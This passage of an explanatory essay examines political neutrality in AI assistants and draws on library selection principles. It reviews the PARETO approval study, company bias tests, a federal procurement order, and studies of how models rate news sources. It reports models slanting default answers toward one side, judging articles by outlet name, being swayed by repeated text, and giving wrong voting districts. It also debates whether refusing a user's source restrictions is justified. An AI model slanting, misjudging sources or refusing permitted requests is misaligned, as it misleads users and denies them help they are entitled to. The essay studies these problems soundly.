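
Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 issues that divide Americans over values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they collected ten questions, ranging from strongly for a policy to strongly against it, and adapted almost all of them from real Reddit posts. Five models from early 2026 (GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) answered all 200 questions with minimal prompting. For each question, GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer from each side and a "balanced" answer, which gave each side one short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers in total.

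The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one randomly chosen answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The team published the resulting 208,152 ratings in a dataset named PARETO. The scale runs from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with "agree" at 0.75. The table shows average approval across the 20 issues.

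| Answer | People on the more conservative side | People on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

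By default, every model except Grok pleased the liberal side more, and GPT had the largest gap. General distrust of AI among conservatives probably doesn't explain this, because they rated the balanced answers almost as highly as liberals did. On school vouchers and hate speech, though, most of the models' default answers pleased the conservative side more.

Grok's tiny average gap is less impressive than it looks because its default answers reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues, leaving them in much the same position as draft B. Gaps in opposite directions also offset each other in the average. Grok pleased liberals more on abortion and a universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxes on the wealthy.

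The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%. People liked them less than answers that took their own side, but by less than 10% on average. Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower on average. GPT 5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, so the study doesn't show how well the other models would have done with the same instructions.

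Approval is least useful as a standard when people object to hearing the other side at all. When GPT switched from taking their side to giving a balanced answer, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving money from police to social services. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "there are not two sides of this coin".

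Politically charged questions also lowered approval significantly, especially for the default answers. One question in the dataset begins "Don't you think dehumanizing language can be damaging", which leads the model toward agreeing before it has discussed free speech. But the participants judged answers to other people's questions, and someone who had typed an angry question might react differently to a calm, two-sided reply.

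Stray and colleagues describe the best answers as winning high approval from both sides. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, but a plain "agree" is 0.75. Lukewarm acceptance from both sides may be all that an answer about abortion can achieve, though most of the default answers got less than that from conservatives.

### When approval and truth come apart

A group can approve of a false statement. Stray and colleagues tested only policy questions, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect raters to object to misleading arguments, which would push the preferred answer toward the facts, but they leave testing this to future research. Their expectation seems reasonable for tariffs, since supporters and opponents can check the same price figures. It is much less convincing when a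 false belief defines one of the groups, as with people who think vaccines cause autism.

The definition therefore depends heavily on who counts as a side. The researchers suggest that if an answer has room for *k* positions, any group with similar views that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population should be represented. With room for four, a belief shared by a quarter of the country would be included however weak the evidence for it. They argue that a belief with so many followers is no longer fringe, and that excluded factions may turn against democracy. They would make exceptions, such as for incitement to violence. Their rule may suit a legislature better than a medical question, since a parent deciding about a vaccine needs to know what the studies found.

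They also respond to the complaint, familiar from the library debate, that treating unequal groups equally preserves the existing order. They say that equal approval helps minorities because it gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. The first point is arithmetically correct, but a small group can be powerful, and on a question like taxing the wealthy the rule would give such a group the same protection.

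### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible under any definition. On philosophical grounds, they argue that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, that no point on the political spectrum is neutral because moderates hold a political position too, and that doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because an action's effects are uncertain and its motives are hidden. They also give technical reasons. They say that people with biases produce the training data and ratings, and that because a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

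The premise about values is true, but it doesn't rule out what the writer Sarah Constantin describes as relative neutrality, which is being neutral between particular parties in a particular dispute without being neutral about everything. A tennis umpire is committed to the rules of tennis and can still treat both players alike. An assistant committed to tolerance and accuracy can likewise be neutral between Lighthizer and Irwin, though not between either of them and someone who wants to silence him.

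The point about moderates applies to an assistant that recommends a compromise, such as a moderate tariff, but not to one that only reports what each side thinks, because it recommends nothing. Inaction sometimes favours the stronger side, as it clearly does when a voter can't find out where to register. It is harder to say which side is stronger on tariffs, since the government favours them and most economists do not.

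Motives are hard to verify, but outsiders can measure answers without knowing the motives behind them. They can also estimate some effects by experiment, as the study of Biden's support did.

The study of balanced answers weakens the technical premises. Telling GPT 5.4 to present both sides reduced the gap between liberals and conservatives from 0.12 in its default answers to 0.01 without retraining, even though biased data and ratings may well explain the default gap. Randomness is also manageable, because a company can sample many answers and measure how often they favor one side.

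These replies don't refute the more modest claim that no answer will be neutral to everyone about everything. Fisher and colleagues also want developers to keep aiming for neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways to approximate it. In the table below, the first four apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole AI system, and the last to all the systems on the market.

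| Approximation | In the dispute over tariffs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It explains what a tariff is and stops there | Users get frustrated, and the choice of facts can imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and answers get long |
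| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | A labelled slant can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives users in Texas and California the same answer | It ignores differences in what users need |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | It may reinforce what users already believe |
| System transparency | The company publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
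| Neutrality through diversity | People choose among assistants with different leanings | People get contradictory answers, and some systems may spread misinformation |

Uniform neutrality rules out adapting answers to the user, while reflective neutrality requires it. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that a model *M* gives roughly the same answer to question *x* whether the user's details are *K* or *L*. They rate eight approximations of neutrality on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control over the information. Uniform neutrality meets every criterion except user control. Reflective neutrality offers control, usefulness and clarity but fails on safety and fairness. It also hardly seems neutral, since a user who asked about tariffs would get their own opinion back.

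### How OpenAI and Anthropic define neutrality

OpenAI's rule is closer to uniform neutrality. The 29 October 2026 revision of the Model Spec dropped most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

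*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and explains the difference between two kinds of default. A "user-level" principle applies unless the user explicitly overrides it, while hints in the context are enough to change a weaker "guideline". So a user who asks for the best case for tariffs should get it, while one who only sounds like a supporter should get the same balanced answer as anyone else.

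The previous year's edition of the Model Spec was more detailed. It said the model should describe significant views fairly and give each attention according to its level of support. "Support" could mean evidence or followers, and the two readings produce quite different answers on vaccines and autism. The edition partly resolved this ambiguity by calling for evidence-based answers to factual questions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance matters for a question like "Why have the tariffs closed every factory in Ohio?", which balancing viewpoints cannot answer well.

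Anthropic has a similar policy in its constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most views on request, and generally not volunteer political opinions. Claude should still be accurate when the facts are politically sensitive. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the constitution is a crucial part of training, but warns that Claude's answers may not always follow it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

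### How the companies test their models

OpenAI explained its test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that run from charged liberal wording to charged conservative wording. On border security, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer for five types of bias:

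- user invalidation, such as putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- user escalation, which amplifies the political stance in the question;
- personal political expression, where the model presents an opinion as its own;
- asymmetric coverage, where it emphasises one legitimate view although the user did not ask for a one-sided answer;
- political refusals without a valid reason.

The grader combines these into a score from 0, for no bias, to 1. In October 2025 the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and slightly slanted questions caused little bias. Charged questions caused more, and charged liberal ones caused the most. Human raters in the PARETO study also disliked the answers to charged questions, so two very different methods point to the same weakness.

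OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of political responses could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

The grader can miss biases it shares with the model it grades. If both learned from similar text that a phrase about immigration is neutral, the grader won't flag it, even if half the country finds it loaded. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, so the test would not detect a slant that comes from the choice of sources. The detailed evaluation covered only American English, although OpenAI reports early signs that the same types of bias appear elsewhere.

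*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a test that applies the standard of mirrored requests. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. A grading model compares the two answers for depth, quality of argument and willingness to help. It separately records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

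Comparing paired answers does not test their accuracy. If Claude wrote two polished essays on tariffs that both relied on invented figures, they would still count as even-handed. The comparison also cannot detect bias in answers to requests that have no opposing version, such as whether the tariffs helped. Tests of single exchanges cannot reveal a slant that develops over a long conversation or depends on what the assistant remembers about the user.

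Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests because they measure only a liberal-conservative slant, use no human raters and do not rigorously define terms such as "balance". In their own data, opinions on unions and the death penalty had little relation to the liberal-conservative divide, so a test built on that divide could miss bias on those issues. They also call the tests proprietary and opaque, which is less fair to Anthropic, since it released its prompts and grading instructions. Their point about human raters is the most important. Anthropic tests for even-handedness, but the default answers of its Claude Opus 4.6 still pleased liberals more than conservatives, by 0.06. A grading model that checks for equal effort might not detect that difference.

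### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

The US government set out its own definition in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

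The order covers what agencies buy and does not regulate the assistants that companies offer to the public. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply it. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models and obtain basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, a vendor that fails to fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its system. Neither the order nor the budget office's guidance sets a minimum score on any test of bias.

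Critics object that the government is deciding for itself what counts as neutral. For example, the order calls DEI a dogma, though DEI has both supporters and opponents, like the other 19 issues in the PARETO study. An answer that gave the best case for each side could do well on equal approval, but a vendor might worry that an official would read the answer's first paragraph as promoting DEI. A later administration could keep the order's wording and name a different cause as the dogma.

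Defenders can reply that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that a government has good reason to keep partisan tools out of its offices. Fisher and colleagues note that the First Amendment prevents the government from restricting speech because of the views it expresses. Officials have much more freedom when they choose products for their own use. This defence is weaker if the contract terms also change what everyone else gets. Companies often sell agencies much the same models they offer the public, and training a separate version costs money. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies reacted to the order by tuning their models against tests of neutrality. The order was probably only one cause, since OpenAI traces its test to a commitment to objectivity in the Model Spec, which it published before the order.

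The order also lets vendors comply in a less intrusive way, by disclosing the ideological judgments in their models through system prompts, specifications or test results. They generally don't have to hand over the model's weights. An agency that relied on disclosure would know a model's ideological leaning before buying it.

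## How libraries and AI assistants judge which sources are reliable

An assistant that gives each side of a dispute as much space as the evidence warrants needs a way to decide which sources count as evidence. Librarians make a similar decision whenever they buy or turn down a book, and critics have long accused them of censorship for it.

### Selection and censorship

The profession's usual reply comes from Lester Asheim's 1953 essay *Not Censorship But Selection*, which Pinnell-Stevens, in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, calls the definitive statement on the subject. Asheim used James Joyce's *Ulysses* as an example. A patron might not find it because customs officers had seized it, a local pressure group had forced it off the shelves, or the librarian had decided not to buy it. The patron goes without the book in every case, so Asheim asked whether librarians could honestly call only their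 own decision "selection".

He rejected several easy ways to distinguish librarians from censors. The library was the only real source of books in many towns, so it mattered little that librarians control only their own collections. He admitted that librarians would refuse some books even if money were no problem, so limited budgets don't fully explain their choices. Librarians' standards are no better than censors' either, since both consider the author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community, and both tend to think that authors they agree with are more sincere and write better.

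Asheim concluded that selectors and censors differ in how they apply those standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a work, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. The selector therefore reads the whole book, but the censor picks out offensive passages until "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages". The selector judges the content with a rational adult reader in mind. The censor may judge the author's politics or religion instead, and worries about the most easily corrupted reader. Asheim also considered it censorship when librarians turned down a book to protect their jobs.

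His distinction depends on motives. He knew that people often misreport these, so he wanted to check what they said against what they did. A librarian who cites a tight budget but keeps buying books from one side of a dispute is easy to catch, because anyone can look at the catalogue.

### Two books that are wrong

Asheim wrote mostly about literature, and his test is harder to apply to books that make false factual claims. A research library has a good reason to buy a book arguing that the Holocaust never happened, because historians of antisemitism need to read such books. A small branch with room for ten books on the Second World War has no such reason, and can reject the book because it fails as history. But a librarian who rejects it because readers might believe it has a censor's reason, by Asheim's account. Many librarians would probably have both reasons, and might not know which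 one decided their choice.

In *Callous Disregard* (2010), Andrew Wakefield defends his research suggesting a link between a childhood vaccine and autism. The medical journal *The Lancet* retracted his study that year, and British regulators struck him off the medical register for misconduct. Asheim wanted selectors to judge a book by its contents and not by its author's record. That works for *Ulysses*, but readers can't tell from Wakefield's book whether he reported the children's medical histories accurately. Selectors of factual works therefore have to consider an author's record of accuracy, though not the author's politics or marriage.

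Librarians already judge accuracy when they remove old books. The CREW manual, a widely used American guide to the process, lists "misleading" first among its reasons for removing a book. A public library could reasonably decline Wakefield's book as misleading, or buy a copy because patrons ask for it and want to know what he claims.

If the library buys the book, staff will shelve it by Dewey number with others on its subject, where a worried parent may pick it up first. Staff might want to move it behind the desk or put a warning on the cover. The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems*, a policy adopted in 1951 and last revised in May 2025, opposes both. It distinguishes prejudicial labels from directional aids. A prejudicial label is meant to influence what people think of a work, or to restrict access to it, based on a value judgement about its content or creator.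 A sticker reading "misinformation" would be one. A directional aid, such as a genre sticker, call number or subject heading, helps people find things, and they can ignore it.

The American Library Association objects to prejudicial labels because using them assumes the library knows which ideas are appropriate for its users. *Labeling Systems*, an earlier version of its policy, says that directional labels differ from prejudicial ones "in intent", which is close to Asheim's view. Under the current policy, even a well-meant aid becomes prejudicial if it makes a work harder to reach or implies moral approval.

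The Library of Congress heading "Holocaust denial literature" is a directional aid that helps historians find a book and lets unsuspecting readers know what kind of book it is. Its author would probably call the heading prejudicial, but any heading that satisfied him would mislead everyone else. A heading can apparently express a judgement and still be acceptable, as long as it accurately describes what the work does.

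The American Library Association is stricter about ratings. Its *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A* calls every private group's rating system subjective, whatever the group's politics, and tells libraries not to use any. Staff may still answer questions about ratings and direct patrons to reviews. A librarian can therefore tell a patron who asks about Wakefield's book about the retraction, but the library should not put a sticker about it on the book.

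An assistant cannot follow the rule against prejudicial labels, because it writes sentences about its sources. Calling a book "discredited" applies such a label, but leaving out the problem would keep a parent from learning what matters most. The assistant can do better by giving reasons the user can check, such as "*The Lancet* retracted the study in 2010," instead of only a verdict such as "unreliable."

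### Where an assistant selects

An assistant's choice of sources takes place in several stages, and users can see very little of most of them.

| Stage | What happens | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer decides which texts to collect and filter out | Almost nothing |
| Licences and partnerships | Companies agree on which publishers or data providers supply material | Announcements, but rarely the terms |
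| Search ranking | A search engine puts some pages ahead of others | Usually only the pages that the assistant links to |
| Citation | The model uses some of the retrieved pages | The links |
| Wording | The model writes "prices rose", "prices may have risen" or "critics say prices rose" | The words, but not the reason for them |

Commercial agreements between publishers and AI companies have no close equivalent in Asheim's essay. An assistant may be able to quote a publisher with a licence more easily than an equally good one without. Libraries also depend on what publishers will sell them, but readers can look up what a library holds.

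The wording of an answer can exclude a source almost as effectively as omission. If an assistant states one outlet's figures as fact and introduces another's with "some claim", most readers will discount the second outlet even though the answer links to both.

Patrons can search a library's catalogue to see whether it has a book, and if it doesn't, the branch can often borrow the book from another library. When an assistant retrieves twelve pages and uses four, the user usually sees only those four. Nobody outside the company can then compare the reasons for a rejection with the record of what was rejected. That comparison was Asheim's check on false motives. Many pages are also left out for reasons that are neither selection nor censorship, such as a search query that used a different word.

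Asheim's distinction can still apply to the rules companies write for their assistants. "Prefer pages that show where their figures come from" is a selector's rule, while "Avoid outlets that lead to complaints" resembles the decision of a librarian who fears for her job. If a company published its rules and let users see the pages its assistant had considered, outsiders could tell which kind of rule it uses.

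An assistant can also decline to use a source as evidence without hiding it from users. It should not cite a Holocaust denier's book for the number of people killed at Auschwitz, but if a user asks what deniers claim, it can summarise the book and explain what is wrong with it.

### Models' ratings of news outlets

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested how well models identify reliable outlets. For the 2025 version of the study, they gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. Each model rated each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or returned −1 if it had no information about the site. Yang and Menczer compared these ratings with a list combining ratings from several expert groups, including NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites.

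On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings largely agreed. Their average rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 means two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The average correlation with the experts was only 0.50. Larger models more often reported a site as unknown, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation with the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose web address has the same four letters.

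Yang and Menczer tested nine models for political tilt using 2,683 sites for which they knew whether Democrats or Republicans shared more links to the site on Twitter. They subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's, because left-leaning sites in the sample had higher expert ratings. Seven of the nine models still favoured left-leaning sites to a statistically significant degree. When told to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. When told to identify as independents, they matched the experts' ratings more closely than they did by default.

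In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 news sites' homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were less accurate about reliable sites. GPT-4o mini wrongly called 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models misjudged reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues think the models had learned to associate right-wing vocabulary with misinformation because the two often appear together in training data.

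The homepages made surprisingly little difference. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.86 with a homepage and 0.78 with only a web address, while GPT scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models seem to have relied mainly on each outlet's reputation. Reputation is useful evidence, but it does not help judge a new outlet or a bad article in a good newspaper.

Both studies use expert raters as their standard, and conservative politicians have accused NewsGuard of bias against right-leaning outlets. The models' tilt is larger than these studies found if the politicians are right, and smaller if NewsGuard is too lenient towards such outlets. The companies have since replaced all of these models, so the size of the tilt may have changed.

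### How models choose between named sources

A model that rates outlets unevenly may still judge articles on their merits. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models, most of them small. Each model chose one of three articles about each of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects coverage from the left, centre and right. The researchers hid the outlets' names in some runs, and showed them or swapped them between articles in others.

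Swapping the outlet names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. A right-leaning article did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Most of the larger models favoured those outlets, while small models had weaker preferences. Telling the models not to favour any source did little and sometimes increased their bias. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias*, a news release about a 2025 study by Germani and Spitale, reports a similar pattern in its headline, which says that bias appears once a model is given the source of a text.

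These models behaved like censors by Asheim's standard, because they judged an article by its publisher. But a newspaper's name is evidence of whether it checks its facts, just as Wakefield's record is evidence about his book. Khan and colleagues found that some of the models' preferences were sensible. When recommending papers, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health research and only 19% of the time for computer vision. Other preferences made little sense. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its social media handle. Models that are sensitive to how a name is written may also treat an impostor with a similar name as reliable.

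Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed real reputations altogether. They invented people, places and organisations, wrote pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. They then measured how much the sources changed a model's answer:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

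P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer in table A. If P(A) is 50% without sources and 62% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points.

Thirteen openly available models generally preferred information from government agencies, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But repetition easily reversed the ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's, although the copy added no evidence. When a single table carried the names of two users who agreed, the models still preferred the government's. The reversal apparently came from repeating the text rather than from having more people vouch for it.

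Asking the models to ignore repetition helped but did not consistently restore the original ranking. Retraining one small model and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The tests used multiple-choice questions about invented facts, so the size of the effect in ordinary answers could be quite different. Still, anyone who wants to spread a false claim can copy it onto many websites.

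### Errors in complete answers

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit of AI assistants. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 complete answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness. 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major errors of accuracy. The broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences and were judging how assistants used their own work, so they had reasons to be strict.

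For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the midterm elections, using addresses in every US county. Most questions on this subject can be answered from official records. In 48% of more than 3,000 guides, the chatbot did not name the address's congressional district, which determines the House candidates a voter can choose from. Of the guides that did name a district, 22% named the wrong one, so only about two in five of all the guides named the right one.

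Claude and Alexa+ named the wrong district most often, for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity did so least often, mainly because they rarely named a district at all. A ranking based only on errors would favor these three, even though a voter guide is not much use without a district.

The Post traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites that seemed to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on myvotega.com, whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him. The chatbots also relied heavily on the Ballot Brief, a site made largely with AI tools, whose founder says it draws on official sources. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced partnerships with Democracy Works, which provides official voting information, but these did not prevent serious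 errors, and such partnerships help little when a model answers from a less reliable source.

### Should the assistant judge for the user?

The main practical argument for letting an assistant judge sources is that users cannot check everything themselves. Loru and colleagues asked 50 people in Rome to assess Italian news sites by choosing criteria, reading the homepage and opening up to two articles. On the 27 sites that the researchers could also test with AI agents, the participants did no better than chance at distinguishing sites NewsGuard rated reliable from those it rated unreliable. They paid attention to tone and writing style but seldom considered who owned the site. The AI agents caught every unreliable site, but they also rejected 77% of the sites that the participants considered reliable. The sample was small and young, but few people have time to investigate a site's owners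 before reading its news.

An assistant that refused to judge reliability would still have to choose its sources. If it chose the most popular ones, people could manipulate it by buying followers or posting many copies of one claim. If it accepted whatever the search engine listed first, it could cite a hobbyist's website about Georgia's congressional districts.

AI companies, however, have far more power over sources than any library, whose mistakes stay local. In Yang and Menczer's study, the models' ratings agreed with each other much more than with the experts' ratings, so users who switch to another assistant may well encounter the same mistake. A new outlet with little reputation would struggle to reach users through any of them. The bias against reliable right-leaning outlets is a more immediate problem, because it gives conservatives good reason to distrust the answers.

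Experts also make mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne", and it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. An assistant that dismissed every source contradicting the organisation would have hidden the views of the scientists who were right. But most people who contradict medical authorities are wrong, and a parent reading Wakefield in 2010 would have done better to trust the authorities.

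How much an assistant should rely on its own judgement depends on what it can check. For questions about a ballot, it should use the election office's records, even if many other sites disagree. For a medical question, it should report the consensus with its date and supporting evidence, so that users can see what might change it. On whether the tariffs have helped, it can check each outlet's figures but has much less basis for ranking their opinions. In all these cases, when choosing sources, it should give more weight to how well a source documents its claims than to how famous it is.

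### A user who allows only trusted outlets

So far, ChatGPT does not seem to choose very different sources for different users. In the Princeton audit, the Center for Information Technology Policy found no substantial difference between the sources ChatGPT used with memory on and off. But users can ask for particular sources. Suppose a user asks whether the tariffs have helped the country and tells the assistant to use only three named outlets, all of which support the tariffs.

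The assistant could follow the user's instruction. A librarian would fetch three magazines for a patron without lecturing them about others, and the user may have good reasons for her list. Khan and colleagues suggest that users may need ways to adjust or override a model's source preferences, and their results indicate that telling a model what to prioritise works better than asking it to be unbiased. When they told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price in choosing among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest one 70% of the time, up from 48%. A ban on other sources would be easier to enforce, since software can restrict the search to three websites.

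Even so, the assistant cannot fully comply. It can limit what it searches and cites, but it cannot remove what the model learned in pretraining from outlets the user distrusts. It also has to attribute what it repeats. If one of the three outlets falsely reports that no prices have risen, an assistant that repeats this without naming the outlet makes a false statement of its own.

Refusing would be hard to justify. The user could open the three websites herself, so a refusal would not broaden her view, and it would treat her as the gullible reader whom Asheim's censor worries about. If the three outlets have published nothing on the subject, the assistant should tell her so rather than use other sources.

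In most cases the assistant should obey and state the limitation, such as "This answer uses only your three outlets, all of which support the tariffs." That statement should come first, because the Post found that chatbots often put their warnings beneath long and partly wrong answers. If every answer carried a warning, the user could rightly object that she knows what she asked for, so one mention is probably enough until something changes.

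The assistant should do more when an outlet makes a mistake that she might act on. If an outlet on her list prints the wrong date for an election, the assistant should give her the correct date and say that it comes from the election office, even though she did not list that source. It does not need to correct an outlet that merely argues that steel jobs are worth higher prices.

The model has to decide when to add these warnings, and its own political leaning could affect the decision. Users with conservative source lists might get more warnings than users with liberal lists of the same quality. A company could check this by running mirrored requests with a conservative list and a liberal list that have similar records of accuracy, then counting the warnings for each.

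## Which parts of an answer should follow the user's preferences

A user who limits her assistant to three outlets wants to control where its evidence comes from. Other users ask for shorter sentences, advice that fits the law where they live, or an answer from a conservative point of view. These requests change different parts of an answer, which has roughly four layers:

- delivery: the language, length, tone and reading level;
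- relevance: the facts and examples that suit the user's location, occupation or purpose;
- value frame: the moral or political standpoint from which the answer argues;
- evidence: what the answer presents as true, and with how much confidence.

A user has the strongest claim to decide how an answer is presented, such as whether an explanation of tariffs is in Spanish, because she knows what she finds readable and nobody else has a stake in the choice. She usually also knows best what she needs the answer for. She has at least as good a claim as a software company to decide which values an answer should be based on. Her preferences have no bearing on matters of fact, such as whether import prices rose.

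The layers overlap. A 50-word limit is a delivery preference, but it may remove the sentence saying that economists disagree. A user who wants the assistant to write "illegal aliens", or "undocumented immigrants", may consider the term ordinary vocabulary, while other readers will see a political standpoint. A change in relevance can also slant an answer without adding a false statement. It is safest to judge a change by the lowest layer on the list that it affects, so an assistant should treat a word limit that removes a crucial caveat as a change to the evidence.

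### Requested or inferred, disclosed or silent

It also matters whether the user requested an adaptation or the system inferred it from something she once said or from how she writes. An adaptation is disclosed if the user can tell that it happened and why, and silent otherwise.

Users normally know about changes they requested, but someone may forget a custom instruction from two years ago. A developer, meaning a company that builds its own product on the model, may also request changes. The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* included an example in which a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks whether it believes in affirmative action then gets a plain "No". OpenAI acknowledged that this user may not know about the developer's instruction.

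The table below suggests how an assistant should treat each combination.

| Layer | The user requests it | The system infers it and discloses it | The system infers it silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Follow | Follow | Usually fine, such as replying in the language of the question |
| Relevance | Follow | Follow, and let the user correct it | Fine when little depends on the guess |
| Value frame | Follow, with a short label | Offer the frame without adopting it | Avoid |
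| Evidence | Decline, except for fiction and the like | Decline | Decline |

Librarians have long adapted their help in similar ways. In a reference interview, they fit the material to a need the patron has just described. In readers' advisory, the service of helping patrons find books they will enjoy, the librarian asks about a book the patron liked and listens for what made it enjoyable. Joyce Saricks, an Illinois librarian who co-wrote a standard handbook on the subject, called qualities such as pace, characters and tone a book's appeal. The librarian usually states any inference aloud: "You liked the slow build-up, so you might try this one." The patron can then reply that she liked the setting instead.

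Readers' advisory can even follow a patron's values, as when a librarian finds more Christian novels for someone who enjoys them. But the librarian chooses among books whose text is the same for every reader. An assistant writes a new text for each user, so it can also change what the text says to fit the user's values.

### Four cases

If a parent asks an assistant to "explain tariffs to my seven-year-old," it should use short words and perhaps a toy from abroad as an example, and it can leave out nearly all of the economics. It should not say that the foreign country pays the tariff, because the importer pays it. A child can understand the accurate version: "The company that brings the toy here has to pay extra, so the toy might cost more." Inferring a reading level is riskier than following a request. If the model takes misspellings as a sign that the user is a child, an adult with dyslexia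 may get a children's version without knowing that a fuller one was available.

Suppose a woman says she is Catholic and asks how to think about in vitro fertilization (IVF) from within Church teaching. She has chosen the values she wants the answer to work from, so a survey of secular ethics would not answer her question. The assistant should explain that the Church considers IVF wrong because it separates conception from sex between spouses and often involves destroying embryos, but accepts treatments that help a couple conceive through intercourse. The answer must still be accurate. The assistant shouldn't tell her that the Church has no objection to IVF in order to please her, or exaggerate the medical risks to support the doctrine.

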